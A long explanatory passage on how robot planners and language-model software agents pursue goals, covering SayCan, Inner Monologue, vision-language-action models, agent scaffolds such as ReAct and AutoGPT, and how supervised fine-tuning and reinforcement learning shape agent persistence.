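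SayCan does more than borrow the user's goal, because the language model also fills in what the user left out. When someone said they had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack, SayCan brought water and an apple. For a spill, the language model supplies the idea of using a sponge, and if it supplied a worse idea, the robot would pursue that one just as steadily. Ichter and Hausman count it as a safety benefit that the model can only choose from a list of approved skills. The list rules out the vacuum cleaner, but it restricts only single steps, not their combined effect. For example, if the list included "go to the stove" and "put down the sponge," the robot could leave a sponge on a hot stove.

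SayCan also doesn't represent its goal in a form it could check. It has no equivalent of V-JEPA 2-AC's energy function, which measures how close a predicted scene is to the goal. It stops when "done" is a likely enough next line of the plan, whether or not the table is clean. Its many early stops on long tasks happened because the text of the plan looked complete before the task was finished.

SayCan can accidentally acquire a bias that slightly resembles a goal of its own. While writing the prompt, Ahn and colleagues noticed that if too many of the example plans involved the same object, the ratings tilted towards that object. A prompt full of apples would make the robot somewhat more likely to fetch apples that nobody had asked for. This tendency would persist across instructions and would not come from any user. It is still better described as a bias than a goal, because it would not help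 the robot get around an obstacle to reach an apple, and an engineer could remove it by editing the examples.

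## Feedback and replanning in robot planners after SayCan

SayCan's prompt lists the skills the robot has started, but not whether they worked. If the robot fails to grasp a sponge, the language model keeps planning as if the robot were holding it. Later in 2022, Wenlong Huang, SayCan co-author Fei Xia and others addressed this with Inner Monologue, a system that adds what happened to the prompt.

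### One missed grasp in two designs

Inner Monologue adds three kinds of text to the prompt. A success detector reports whether the last skill worked, a scene description lists what the camera shows, and people can answer questions or correct the robot. The language model needs no further training to use this feedback.

If the gripper closes just beside the sponge, a robot running SayCan drives off without it. In Inner Monologue, the program adds a line to the language model's text stating that the grasp failed. The model's training text contains many stories of people who drop something and try again, so a second attempt becomes a likely next line. With invented numbers, the language score for "pick up the sponge" might be 0.70 and the score for "bring it to you" 0.05. If the program still multiplies these by affordance scores of 0.90 and 0.95, the products are 0.63 and about 0.05, and the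 robot tries again. The model has the same weights in both designs and still predicts the next line of a text, but in Inner Monologue that text includes the result of the robot's action.

This is only as good as the detector. Say that 70% of grasps succeed and the detector is right 90% of the time, whatever the result. In SayCan, the robot would set off with the sponge 70% of the time. If it instead keeps starting over until the detector reports success, the probability that it has the sponge when it leaves is

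$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95.$$

The price is some wasted effort, because the detector will sometimes report a failure when the sponge is already in the gripper.

Huang's team found that feedback significantly improved how often robots completed instructions, both in tabletop tasks and in a real kitchen. A more recent experiment, in *PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of checking results. It uses a robot arm whose planner includes a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. The VLM describes the state of the scene and the goal in a formal planning language, and a conventional search program computes the sequence of actions. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, the gripper must be empty before it picks up an apple, and it should be holding the apple afterwards. After each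 action, the VLM receives a new picture and checks whether the expected effect occurred. If not, the robot retries or the program makes a new plan.

Guo and colleagues compared three versions of their system on the task of putting three fruits in a bowl. During each trial, a person took the second fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. All three versions had the same VLM, cameras and skills. In the first, the VLM wrote the actions directly. The second used the formal planner without checking results, and the third, the full system, used the planner and checked results. The first two performed about equally badly, since both carried on as if the fruit were still in the gripper. The full system detected the loss, planned again and finished the task. Formal planning alone therefore did little for persistence, and the improvement came from adding the checks.

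The full system passes the working test, in which the usual route is blocked, but like SayCan it would fail the stricter test of Kenton and colleagues. If "pick up the apple" now picked up a pear, the checks would detect a failure every time, but the planning program would keep choosing that action because its description of each action is fixed. A planner that reads a history in ordinary language could in principle detect the pattern and request the pear when it needed the apple.

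### One network from camera to motors

A different approach removes the separate planner and uses a vision-language-action model (VLA) to turn images and an instruction directly into robot actions. An early example is RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. The company took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on robot recordings in which each movement was written as a series of tokens, so the model controls the arm by predicting the next token. This is behaviour cloning, but the network starts out having learned much of what the web contains about things like sponges and spills. Newer VLAs such as π0.5, mentioned earlier as a rival to image-based planners, output continuous movements instead of tokens but also learn mainly from recorded actions.

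A VLA doesn't need a text report that a grasp has failed, because the next camera image shows an empty gripper. But if its only inputs are the current image $o_t$ and the instruction $l$, its action probabilities $P(a_t \mid o_t, l)$ are the same whenever the scene looks the same, even when the right action depends on what happened earlier.

*Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that exposes this. A red cube lies on the left of a table and a yellow one on the right. The robot must stack red on yellow, return red to its place, and then stack yellow on red. Once red is back, the table looks as it did at the start, but the robot must now make the opposite move. A π0.5 model fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations of the task succeeded in 1 of 20 trials. In the paper's example, it repeats the wrong stage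 when the earlier scene reappears. Training on reward instead of demonstrations would not by itself solve this, since the model would still lack information about which stages it had completed.

One remedy is to have the network make a plan before it moves. In *Thinking in Text and Images*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a network, using only supervised learning, to produce a plan from the first camera image. For each stage of the task, the plan has a short text and a generated picture of how the scene should look when the stage ends. The network keeps the plan as an input while it chooses actions from new camera images. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several stages, it succeeded 92.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% with pictures alone, 62.0% with text alone and 37.7% with no plan.

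The last comparison probably overstates the storyboard's benefit. VLA-0, a rival model that outputs actions directly, scored 87.6% on the same tasks, so a network can do well on them without a written plan. The storyboard is also fixed once written. The arm can correct for small disturbances, and performance fell only moderately when the team shifted the robot's movements by 2 cm. But if the plan is wrong or out of date, the system doesn't replace it.

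### A planner that calls a VLA as a tool

Other developers have kept SayCan's division of labour and replaced both halves with stronger models, as Google DeepMind did in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The planner is a vision-language model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It can call a vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, in much the same way as it calls a web search.

If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner looks up the itinerary and weather forecast with the user's permission, chooses suitable clothes, and sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA splits this into movements of a few seconds each. It can also generate short notes before moving, such as that the gripper should go left. Meanwhile, the planner uses the camera images to judge when the step is complete, then sends the next instruction.

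Unlike SayCan's planner, this one can send any sentence. That makes the robot far more flexible but loses the safety benefit that Ichter and Hausman saw in a fixed list of skills.

The planner and the vision-language-action model (VLA) each have their own feedback loop. In one example, a water bottle slips out of a humanoid robot's right hand and lands near its left. The VLA's next note is to pick it up with the left hand, and the planner doesn't have to intervene.

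The team tested the system on eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules or memorising how a desk was arranged and restoring it. The VLA alone scored at most 44% on a measure of partial progress, while with the planner it often came close to 80%. The team also tried the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner and classified the failed steps by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
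|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. The same VLA also failed less often with the better planner, perhaps because it received clearer instructions.

The VLA was trained on recordings from three kinds of robot, along with text, images and video from the internet. But both models are built on Gemini, which was probably trained with RL, so their success is weak evidence about what models trained only to predict can do. The same is true of an earlier demonstration in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), where Gemini 2.0 controlled a robot by writing code, without fine-tuning on robot actions.

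### Reporting progress before a step has failed

A planner that waits for each step to finish may lose a lot of time on a hopeless grasp, but checking every few movements means running a large model constantly. Lei and colleagues reduce this computation with an arrangement they call VLAs-as-Tools. The planner sends a vision-language-action model (VLA) an instruction and a type of movement, such as "grasp" or "pull". While the VLA carries this out, it also outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates its progress.

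To train this estimate, the team cut demonstrations into short segments, one for each step. In a segment of $T$ frames, the correct answer for frame $t$ is

$$p_t^* = \frac{t-1}{T-1},$$

so it rises evenly from 0 in the first frame to 1 in the last. When the robot is running, a simple program monitors the estimate. If it passes 0.90, the program moves on to the next step. If it stops rising, the program asks the planner for a new plan. After a missed grasp, the images no longer look like the later part of a successful one, so the estimate levels off.

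The estimate measures how far along similar-looking moments were in the demonstrations, which weren't labelled for whether the object was in the gripper. The monitor could therefore miss a failure that looks like success. But on LIBERO-Long, π0.5 with this monitor called the planner an average of only 0.2 times per attempt after the initial plan, compared with 57 times when a VLM checked the scene every five steps. The monitor triggered replanning in 11.4% of attempts, and 61.4% of those succeeded.

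Lei and colleagues then compared the arrangement with an ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm. Both had the same 30 demonstrations per task, the same number of training steps and the same 20 starting positions.

| Task | Fine-tuned π0.5 | With planner and progress signal |
|---|---|---|
| Put two cubes in two bowls | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Stack, restore, stack the other way | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
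| Rearrange three cubes and two bowls (24 steps) | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| All | 16.7% | 58.3% |

The clearest gain is in the stacking task, where the planner has a record of which stages are complete. The gain on the longest task could easily be chance with so few trials. Both versions were trained with the same robot data and amount of computing, but the second also benefits from the planner's own, much larger training.

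Adding a planner can lower a robot's success rate. When the team used one to direct VLAs that had learned only from whole-task demonstrations, success on LIBERO-Long fell from 92.4% to 80.4% for π0.5 and from 92.0% to 80.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. Such a VLA has learned to carry out a complete task, so it may not do only the step it is given. After retraining on single steps, π0.5 reached 96.0% without the planner and 97.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from making the VLA follow short instructions reliably. The planner matters more in tasks like the stacking one, where the camera image lacks information the robot needs.

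Lei and colleagues used only demonstrations in their real-robot training. In separate simulated experiments, they also trained with RL, which rewarded only the completion of single steps, as in SayCan. The planners they tried in simulation were general models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, which were probably also trained with RL.

### Memory written in words

*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) comes closer to a robot planner trained without reward. Its planner is PaliGemma, a small VLM. At each decision, the planner receives the user's instruction $l$, the current image $o_t$ and its own previous memory $m_{t-1}$, a sentence or two of text. It outputs a new memory $m_t$ and the next step $s_t$, which a VLA carries out.

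If the task is to turn on a radio, the memory might first record that the robot is moving to the red radio on the coffee table. Later it might record that the robot has reached the radio and is about to pick it up. Finished stages shrink to a few words, so the memory stays short however long the task lasts.

Both networks learned by supervision, the planner from text and the VLA from recorded actions. A larger model, either Gemini 3.5 Flash or Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the example memories from demonstration frames and people's notes on which skill was under way. Reward may have influenced these memories indirectly, through the training of the model that wrote them, but the team does not report using reward to train the planner or the VLA.

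In a simulated task, a humanoid robot had to pick up a package, place it in a scanning area with its barcode facing up, and then put it in a bin. Plain π0.5 completed 41.7% of the stages on average, compared with 63.9% when it had the memory. With four packages to sort, the average rose from 31.3% to 46.9%. Without memory, the robot sometimes headed straight for the bin without scanning the package. In the radio task, it picked up the radio and then prepared to put it down without having pressed the button.

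With memory, success at pressing the button rose only from 0% to 10%, because the robot often missed the button even when the planner had chosen the right step. On a real robot with a short pick-and-place task, the improvement from 62.5% to 66.3% amounts to one extra success in 20 trials at each of the last three stages, too small a difference to show whether memory helped. Xu and colleagues do not report how much the simulated results vary between runs.

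In the real-robot logs, plain π0.5 could get stuck after a failed grasp until time ran out. The version with memory could record that the object was not secure, then instruct the VLA to reopen the gripper and try again, even though nobody had programmed a recovery routine.

Memory and progress signals help a robot persist in different ways. A progress signal lets it retry a failed grasp, but without memory it may forget, once it has the radio, that it still has to press the button. If it has memory but no reliable signal, it can follow the steps in the right order and still go wrong, because it records steps as done when they failed. SayCan had this second problem. Its only memory was the plan in its prompt, and it had no reliable signal of whether each step had worked.

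A written memory can also preserve a mistake. If it wrongly records that the robot has pressed a radio's button, the planner bases each later decision on that record, and only a camera image that clearly contradicts it is likely to correct the error. The camera may not provide such an image, because a silent radio looks much like one that is playing.

### How well general models plan for robots

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real-world jobs, measured planning separately. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models direct a robot through household delivery tasks, each part of responding to a request to pass the butter. The test left out the VLA so that poor motor control would not obscure the quality of the planning. DigiTimes reports that the robot was a TurtleBot 4, built on a robot vacuum cleaner's base, and that the six models included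 GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People who steered the robot from a computer, using the same controls as the models, averaged 95%, while the best model scored 40%. Since both had the same robot and controls, the difference must lie in how they used them. These models are more than a year old, though, so the result is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do.

Guo and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on the separate jobs within their planner. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

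| Model | Turning the task into a formal plan | Checking an action | Pointing to an object | Checking the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.9 | 64.8 | 9.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.2 | 58.2 | 16.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 30.8 | 74.6 | 88.1 | 96.9 |

They attribute the failures of cloud-based models mostly to errors in locating objects and checking results, and much less to misunderstanding the task. Checking errors add up because the system checks so often. Sorting three objects takes six checks, so a model that is right 90% of the time has a $0.9^6$, or about 53%, chance of getting all six right. GPT-5.2 is right 58.2% of the time, which lowers the chance to about 4% and fits its near-zero success in the full sorting task. A typical mistake was to claim that the gripper was empty just after it had picked something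 up.

The explanation fits the Gemini models better than the others. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-Plus also failed to produce a usable formal plan more than half the time.

It also seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's table, where wrong plans caused most of the failures with Gemini 2.5 Flash and errors in judging success were rare. But the two systems give their models different work. In PLanAR, a conventional program orders the actions, so the VLM can't make ordering mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to order the actions itself, and several of its tasks also required searching the web or remembering how things had been earlier.

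Planning in tight spaces is hard even for a model that is told where everything is. In *APIVOT*, Jin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave planners a simulated kitchen, a list of the objects with their positions, and tasks such as storing leftovers in a crowded fridge. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24.5% of cases, and a Gemini model specialised for robotics succeeded in 33.8% (the paper calls it version 1.5 but cites the documentation of its successor, 1.6). In a typical failure, the planner put bowls in the fridge in a sensible order, but the last one didn't fit.

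Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on successful plans. It succeeded in 18.8% of cases before fine-tuning and about 24% after training on plans that contained only words. When it also learned to form an internal representation of how the scene would look after a step, it reached 41.9%. This resembles the prediction step in V-JEPA 2-AC, but it happens within the planner's own reasoning, and no separate search program compares the results. The fine-tuning was entirely supervised, and they suggest RL as a possible next step.

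In *RoboAgent*, Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) trained a planner first by behaviour cloning, then with a method based on DAgger, and finally with RL that rewarded it for choosing suitable next steps. RL is one way to improve a robot planner, but Jin's team more than doubled its starting model's success rate without adding RL.

### When the robot does what it was trained on

Better persistence helps only if the robot is pursuing what the user asked for. Guo and colleagues report that a real robot controlled by π0.5, fine-tuned on 40 sorting demonstrations, sometimes picked up food when told to pick up a toy. This robot had no separate planner, and the fine-tuning used no reward.

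Lei and colleagues measured the tendency in simulation. They took scenes from the training tasks and changed the instruction, for example by naming a different object or asking the robot to stop earlier. A conventionally fine-tuned π0.5 followed the new instruction in only 24.8% of trials and pursued the original training task in 60.4%. After retraining on single steps, it followed the new instruction in 54.8% of trials and pursued the original task in 45.4%.

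This system, trained on demonstrations, works towards an outcome nobody has asked for across many different instructions. That is closer to having a goal of its own than SayCan's slight preference for apples was. But a system with a goal should also keep pursuing it after a setback, and in one trial that Lei and colleagues illustrate, a conventionally trained VLA did not. It dropped a coffee pot and went on with the remaining movements as if it were still holding it. That looks more like a habit triggered by a familiar scene, much like the lever-pressing network that keeps pressing left after the reward has moved.

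The distinction may not hold as these systems improve. A planner that checks results and tries again will do so for any step it has chosen. If it mistakes an instruction for the familiar task, the feedback that helps it recover from a dropped pot will also help it complete the wrong task.

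## Turning a language model into a software agent on purpose

The kind of loop that lets a robot planner retry a failed grasp also works without a robot. If the language model's text names computer commands instead of physical skills, an ordinary program can carry them out by opening files, searching the web or running code. Engineers call such a program a scaffold, and it can be very short:

```
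history = goal + list of permitted commands
repeat at most 20 times:
    text = model(history)
    command = parse(text)
    if command is "finish": stop
    result = run(command)
    history = history + text + result
```

The `parse` step extracts the command from the model's text, and `run` executes it. The program stops after 20 rounds even if the model never outputs "finish".

Suppose the goal is to add up September's sales and save the total in a file called report.txt.

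| Round | Command in the model's text | Result added to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open sales.csv | No such file |
| 2 | List the files in this folder | notes.txt, sales_september.csv |
| 3 | Open sales_september.csv | 120, 80, 250 |
| 4 | Write 450 to report.txt | File saved |
| 5 | Finish | |

The model first guesses the wrong file name, so its prompt in round 2 contains an error message. In the text it learned from, people who get that message often check which files exist, which makes a command to list the files a likely next line. The system reaches the same outcome by another route, so it passes the working test for goal-directedness.

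It would fail if an engineer deleted `+ result` from the last line. The prompt in round 2 would then contain a request for sales.csv but nothing to indicate a problem, and the model might write a total for a file it had never received.

### What the usual additions do

Tools are the commands the scaffold can run, and they determine which routes the system can take. If its only tool had been for opening files, the system could have guessed other file names but could not have listed the folder.

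On longer tasks, the history can grow too long for the model to take in at once. The scaffold can save notes or old results and put the relevant ones back into the prompt. Otherwise the system may retry an approach that failed an hour earlier.

Some scaffolds prompt the model to divide the goal into a list of sub-tasks and then work through them. This keeps each prompt short and focused, but a mistake in the list affects everything that follows.

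The scaffold implements self-criticism by calling the model again with a prompt to find faults in its plan or work. The second call may rely on the same false assumption as the first, so the criticism is more useful if the prompt also includes independent evidence, such as the output of a failed software test.

Of the additions, only the results from outside are needed to pass the working test. The others help the system deal with more kinds of obstacles, or with the same obstacles over a longer task.

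### ReAct: a loop from prompting alone

Yao, Zhao and colleagues built this loop in *ReAct* (2022) around PaLM, the text predictor that also chose SayCan's skills, without changing the model's weights. The prompt contained one to six examples of people solving similar tasks. Each example mixed actions, their results and "thoughts", which are lines of text such as a note to find a lamp next. A thought affects the model's next prediction but changes nothing outside the prompt.

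One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the player types commands to carry out tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. Another was WebShop, a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million products, where the task is to buy one that fits a description. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% |
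| Same loop without thoughts | 45% | 30.1% |
| Network trained by imitation | 37% | 29.1% |
| Network trained by imitation and RL | not tested | 28.7% |
| Human experts | not tested | 59.6% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several trials. ReAct averaged 57% over six versions of its prompt, and its worst version scored 48%. The comparison with the trained networks provides little evidence about RL, because those networks were much smaller than PaLM and had learned from far less text. It does show that a model with no RL can choose the actions in a working loop, given a few examples.

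Access to outside information did not always help. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct got 27.4% right, compared with 29.4% when PaLM reasoned step by step without looking anything up. In a sample of ReAct's failures, Yao and colleagues attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful and 47% to reasoning errors, including a common one in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. They suspected that the model repeated itself partly because it always chose the most probable next token.

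*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the successes. It attributes performance in ALFWorld mainly to how closely the examples in the prompt match the task, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, can make performance worse. Yao and colleagues did use separate examples for each type of household task. PaLM's ability to get around obstacles may therefore have been limited to tasks much like the ones in its prompt.

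### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

On 17 March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to a post by Matt Webb about the "surprising ease and effectiveness" of putting a language model in a loop. Webb pointed out that the price of using ChatGPT's model had just fallen by 90%, which made such loops much cheaper to run. Within weeks, two free programs made the idea famous.

The investor Yohei Nakajima wrote the first public version of BabyAGI in about a hundred lines of code. It kept a list of tasks and gave the model three prompts: one to carry out the first task, one to add new tasks based on the result, and one to put the list in order. A database stored past results and returned those related to the current task.

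That version of BabyAGI had no tools, so it carried out a task by writing an answer to it. If the task was to ask a supplier for a price, the model could write that the supplier charged $40, and the program would store this as a result. BabyAGI had memory and sub-tasks but received no evidence from outside, so it could not detect that an approach had failed.

AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, could search the web, read and write files and run code. In each round, it prompted the model for a plan, a criticism of that plan and a command. It could therefore pass the working test on small tasks. On larger ones, users found that it often repeated searches, drifted into side tasks or kept planning without finishing anything, while the charges for using the model grew. Continuing the loop is useful only if the model can distinguish progress from repetition, which the models of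 the time often could not do.

Both programs used models that OpenAI had already trained with RL from human feedback. The programs are evidence that an agent loop needs little code, but they don't show what a model trained only to predict text can do.

### Learning from the transcripts of other agents

A prompt has room for only a few examples. Supervised fine-tuning can use thousands, by training the model on transcripts of successful runs. It is behaviour cloning with text as the action. If $M$ is the set of positions in a transcript that hold the agent's own words and commands, the error is

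$$-\sum_{t \in M} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The results of commands stay in the input, but the model is not trained to predict them, because the computer will supply them when the model is in use. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes this method for agents that repair software, trained on about 60,000 examples.

Yao and colleagues tried an early version by fine-tuning PaLM models on 3,000 of PaLM's own transcripts, all of which ended in a correct answer. On the Wikipedia questions, the fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the prompting methods they tested. The fine-tuned 62-billion model likewise beat the 540-billion model with any of those methods. The training was supervised, but the researchers selected transcripts that had succeeded, as SayCan's team did when it kept robot attempts because they had worked.

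*SWE-Lego* (2026) trained a more recent agent by imitation alone, using supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent solved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects.

Imitation can also teach persistence if the transcripts contain it. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on office tasks such as preparing documents from a set of files. The model initially averaged only 6.7 tool uses per task. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to inspect files more actively and keep trying to fix errors.

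### What 78 examples can show

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) claim that very few transcripts are enough to turn a language model into a software agent. They collected 78 requests, mostly from working developers and researchers. Four doctoral students then worked through the requests with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, until every task was complete. The transcripts are long, averaging 42,400 tokens, and include corrections and feedback.

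Fine-tuning on these transcripts raised the score of GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, from 45.1% to 73.5% on the AgencyBench test. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 transcripts from another collection raised its score to only 47.8%. The quality of the examples, or their similarity to the test, mattered more than their number.

But AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and they cover the same two areas as the training data, software development and research. The gain was much smaller on other benchmarks. Averaged over the seven scores that Xiao and colleagues report from them, the model went from 42.1% to 45.6% with tools.

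LIMI also started from a model, GLM-4.5, that its developers say had already been trained with RL, including RL on agent tasks. GLM-4.5 could use tools and complete nearly half of the benchmark before it was trained on any of the 78 transcripts, and the transcripts came from GPT-5, which had also been trained with RL. LIMI is therefore evidence that a few good examples can redirect an existing agent, but not that 78 examples can turn a predictor into an agent.

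The same caution applies to most fine-tuning on transcripts. A student model that copies an RL-trained teacher can learn behaviour that RL produced, much as the chess network in Ruoss and colleagues' experiment learned from the results of a search it never performed.

### From hand-written scaffolds to training inside the loop

In 2023, engineers tried to make agents reliable by adding instructions to the scaffold that told the model when to plan, criticise itself or retry. Developers now also run the scaffold during training and use RL to update the model's weights based on the outcomes of whole tasks.

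A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The program has the model attempt the same task several times, and a check at the end gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the repaired software passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Each attempt then gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, $\bar r$ is 0.25, and the advantage is about 1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. The training algorithm makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, and everything it wrote in the others less likely.

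The scaffold still has to run the commands, but it needs fewer instructions. A model may list the files after an error because attempts in which it did so tended to succeed, even if nobody wrote a rule about missing files. Unlike SayCan's rewards for single skills, the reward here depends on whether the entire sequence completed the task, or at least passed the check.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. RL therefore works best on a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is one reason developers usually fine-tune on transcripts first. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) notes that small or poorly prepared models often gain little from RL, while training on good transcripts alone can give strong performance.

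*T1* (2026) reports results from both stages for a model with 122 billion parameters on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The starting model scored 43.8%. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 49.4%, and RL added another 14.6 points. In a run that applied RL directly to the starting model, the score rose early to 47.2% but never reached the supervised model's score.

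RL-based training has also improved smaller models a lot. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used it to raise a model with 4 billion parameters from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and one with 9 billion from 56.2% to 65.7%. The paper also warns that a new method can look better than it is if researchers compare it with an older method they haven't tuned.

### New abilities or better odds

RL might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable on problem​s it could already solve sometimes. To tell which, researchers give a model $k$ attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called pass@$k$.

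Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 30%. But with 64 attempts, the original model has a $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96%, chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only one of them.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

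Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems the models solved, and the base model had produced at least one valid solution to most of them. The base model also gave high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did increase the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts.

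A high pass@$k$ is useful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt and the failures do no harm. A program can write 128 versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, but it can't try out 128 versions of an email on a customer, because the customer would receive the bad ones too.

The replies disagree about whether RL can take a model beyond its starting point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if the training follows a curriculum. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues describe other work that found models did go further after longer RL training, and work that attributes the apparent gains to new combinations of existing skills. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes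 the limits of the starting model as "largely unbreached".

Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many rounds of interaction might give a different result, since their own tests gave the model no tools or environment to interact with. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small set of articles up to five times. They trained one copy on 200 expert transcripts and another by RL on the questions from those transcripts. The hardest test questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

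With 64 attempts, the starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions, the supervised copy 73 and the RL copy 81. With one attempt, the starting model was slightly ahead of the RL copy, at 36.3% against 33.5%. This pattern is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the agent could do, but the evidence is weak. With 64 attempts, the RL copy solved only five questions that the starting model missed, and it missed one that the starting model solved. If coin tosses had decided those six questions, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

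The difference between RL and supervised training was clearer, with nine questions that only the RL copy solved and one that only the supervised copy solved. In 64 attempts at a question, the supervised copy tried about 15 different series of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 45 for the RL copy. The supervised copy seems to have learned to search the way the experts did and to try fewer alternatives. Since Yue and colleagues saw supervised training widen a model's range, the effect of such training probably depends on how varied the examples are and how much the teacher can add.

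### Where RL helps on long tasks

Zhu and colleagues compared models with and without RL on four kinds of multi-round task, including programming and querying databases. With enough rounds, the RL-trained models stayed ahead even when both kinds of model had many attempts. To find out why, the team put a 4-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version in the same situations partway through a task and scored their next actions.

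The RL-trained version chose a better action than the starting model in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in a simple game of crossing a frozen lake. But when the researchers had just inserted a mistake, it chose better in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases, respectively. It also completed 38.5% of the programming tasks from such a point, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

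GRPO's scoring may explain part of this. A successful attempt might include a careless step and then a correction, and the training makes both more likely.

On long tasks, a model that gets better at correcting its mistakes can seem to have gained a new ability. Suppose two models each make a mistake on 20% of steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. The one that corrects half of its mistakes gets through each step with probability 0.9, while the one that corrects nine in ten does so with probability 0.98.

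| Length of task | Model | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | Corrects half its mistakes | 12% | over 99% |
| 20 steps | Corrects nine in ten | 67% | over 99% |
| 100 steps | Corrects half its mistakes | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 100 steps | Corrects nine in ten | 13% | over 99% |

RL would seem only to raise the chance of success on the short task, as Yue and colleagues found, but on the long one it would seem to make an impossible task possible, even though both models choose from the same kinds of step. Zhu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. The starting model gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's individual actions, but it gave a whole successful run a far lower probability than the RL-trained model did.

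Corrections take extra rounds, so RL's advantage should shrink when rounds are limited. With eight attempts per programming task and the full number of rounds, RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 56.8% to 66.5%. With a quarter of the rounds, the RL-trained model scored 31.5%, below the starting model's 42.8%. Zhu and colleagues largely fixed this by varying the number of rounds during training, which gave 45.5% with a quarter of the rounds and 66.8% with all of them. The weakness therefore came from their original RL setup, and other setups can avoid it.

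Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning in ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after its RL stage, in rooms that were not in its training data. An agent had up to 48 actions to get within two actions of success, and then two more to finish. The supervised version succeeded in 5.8% of runs and the RL version in 79.2%.

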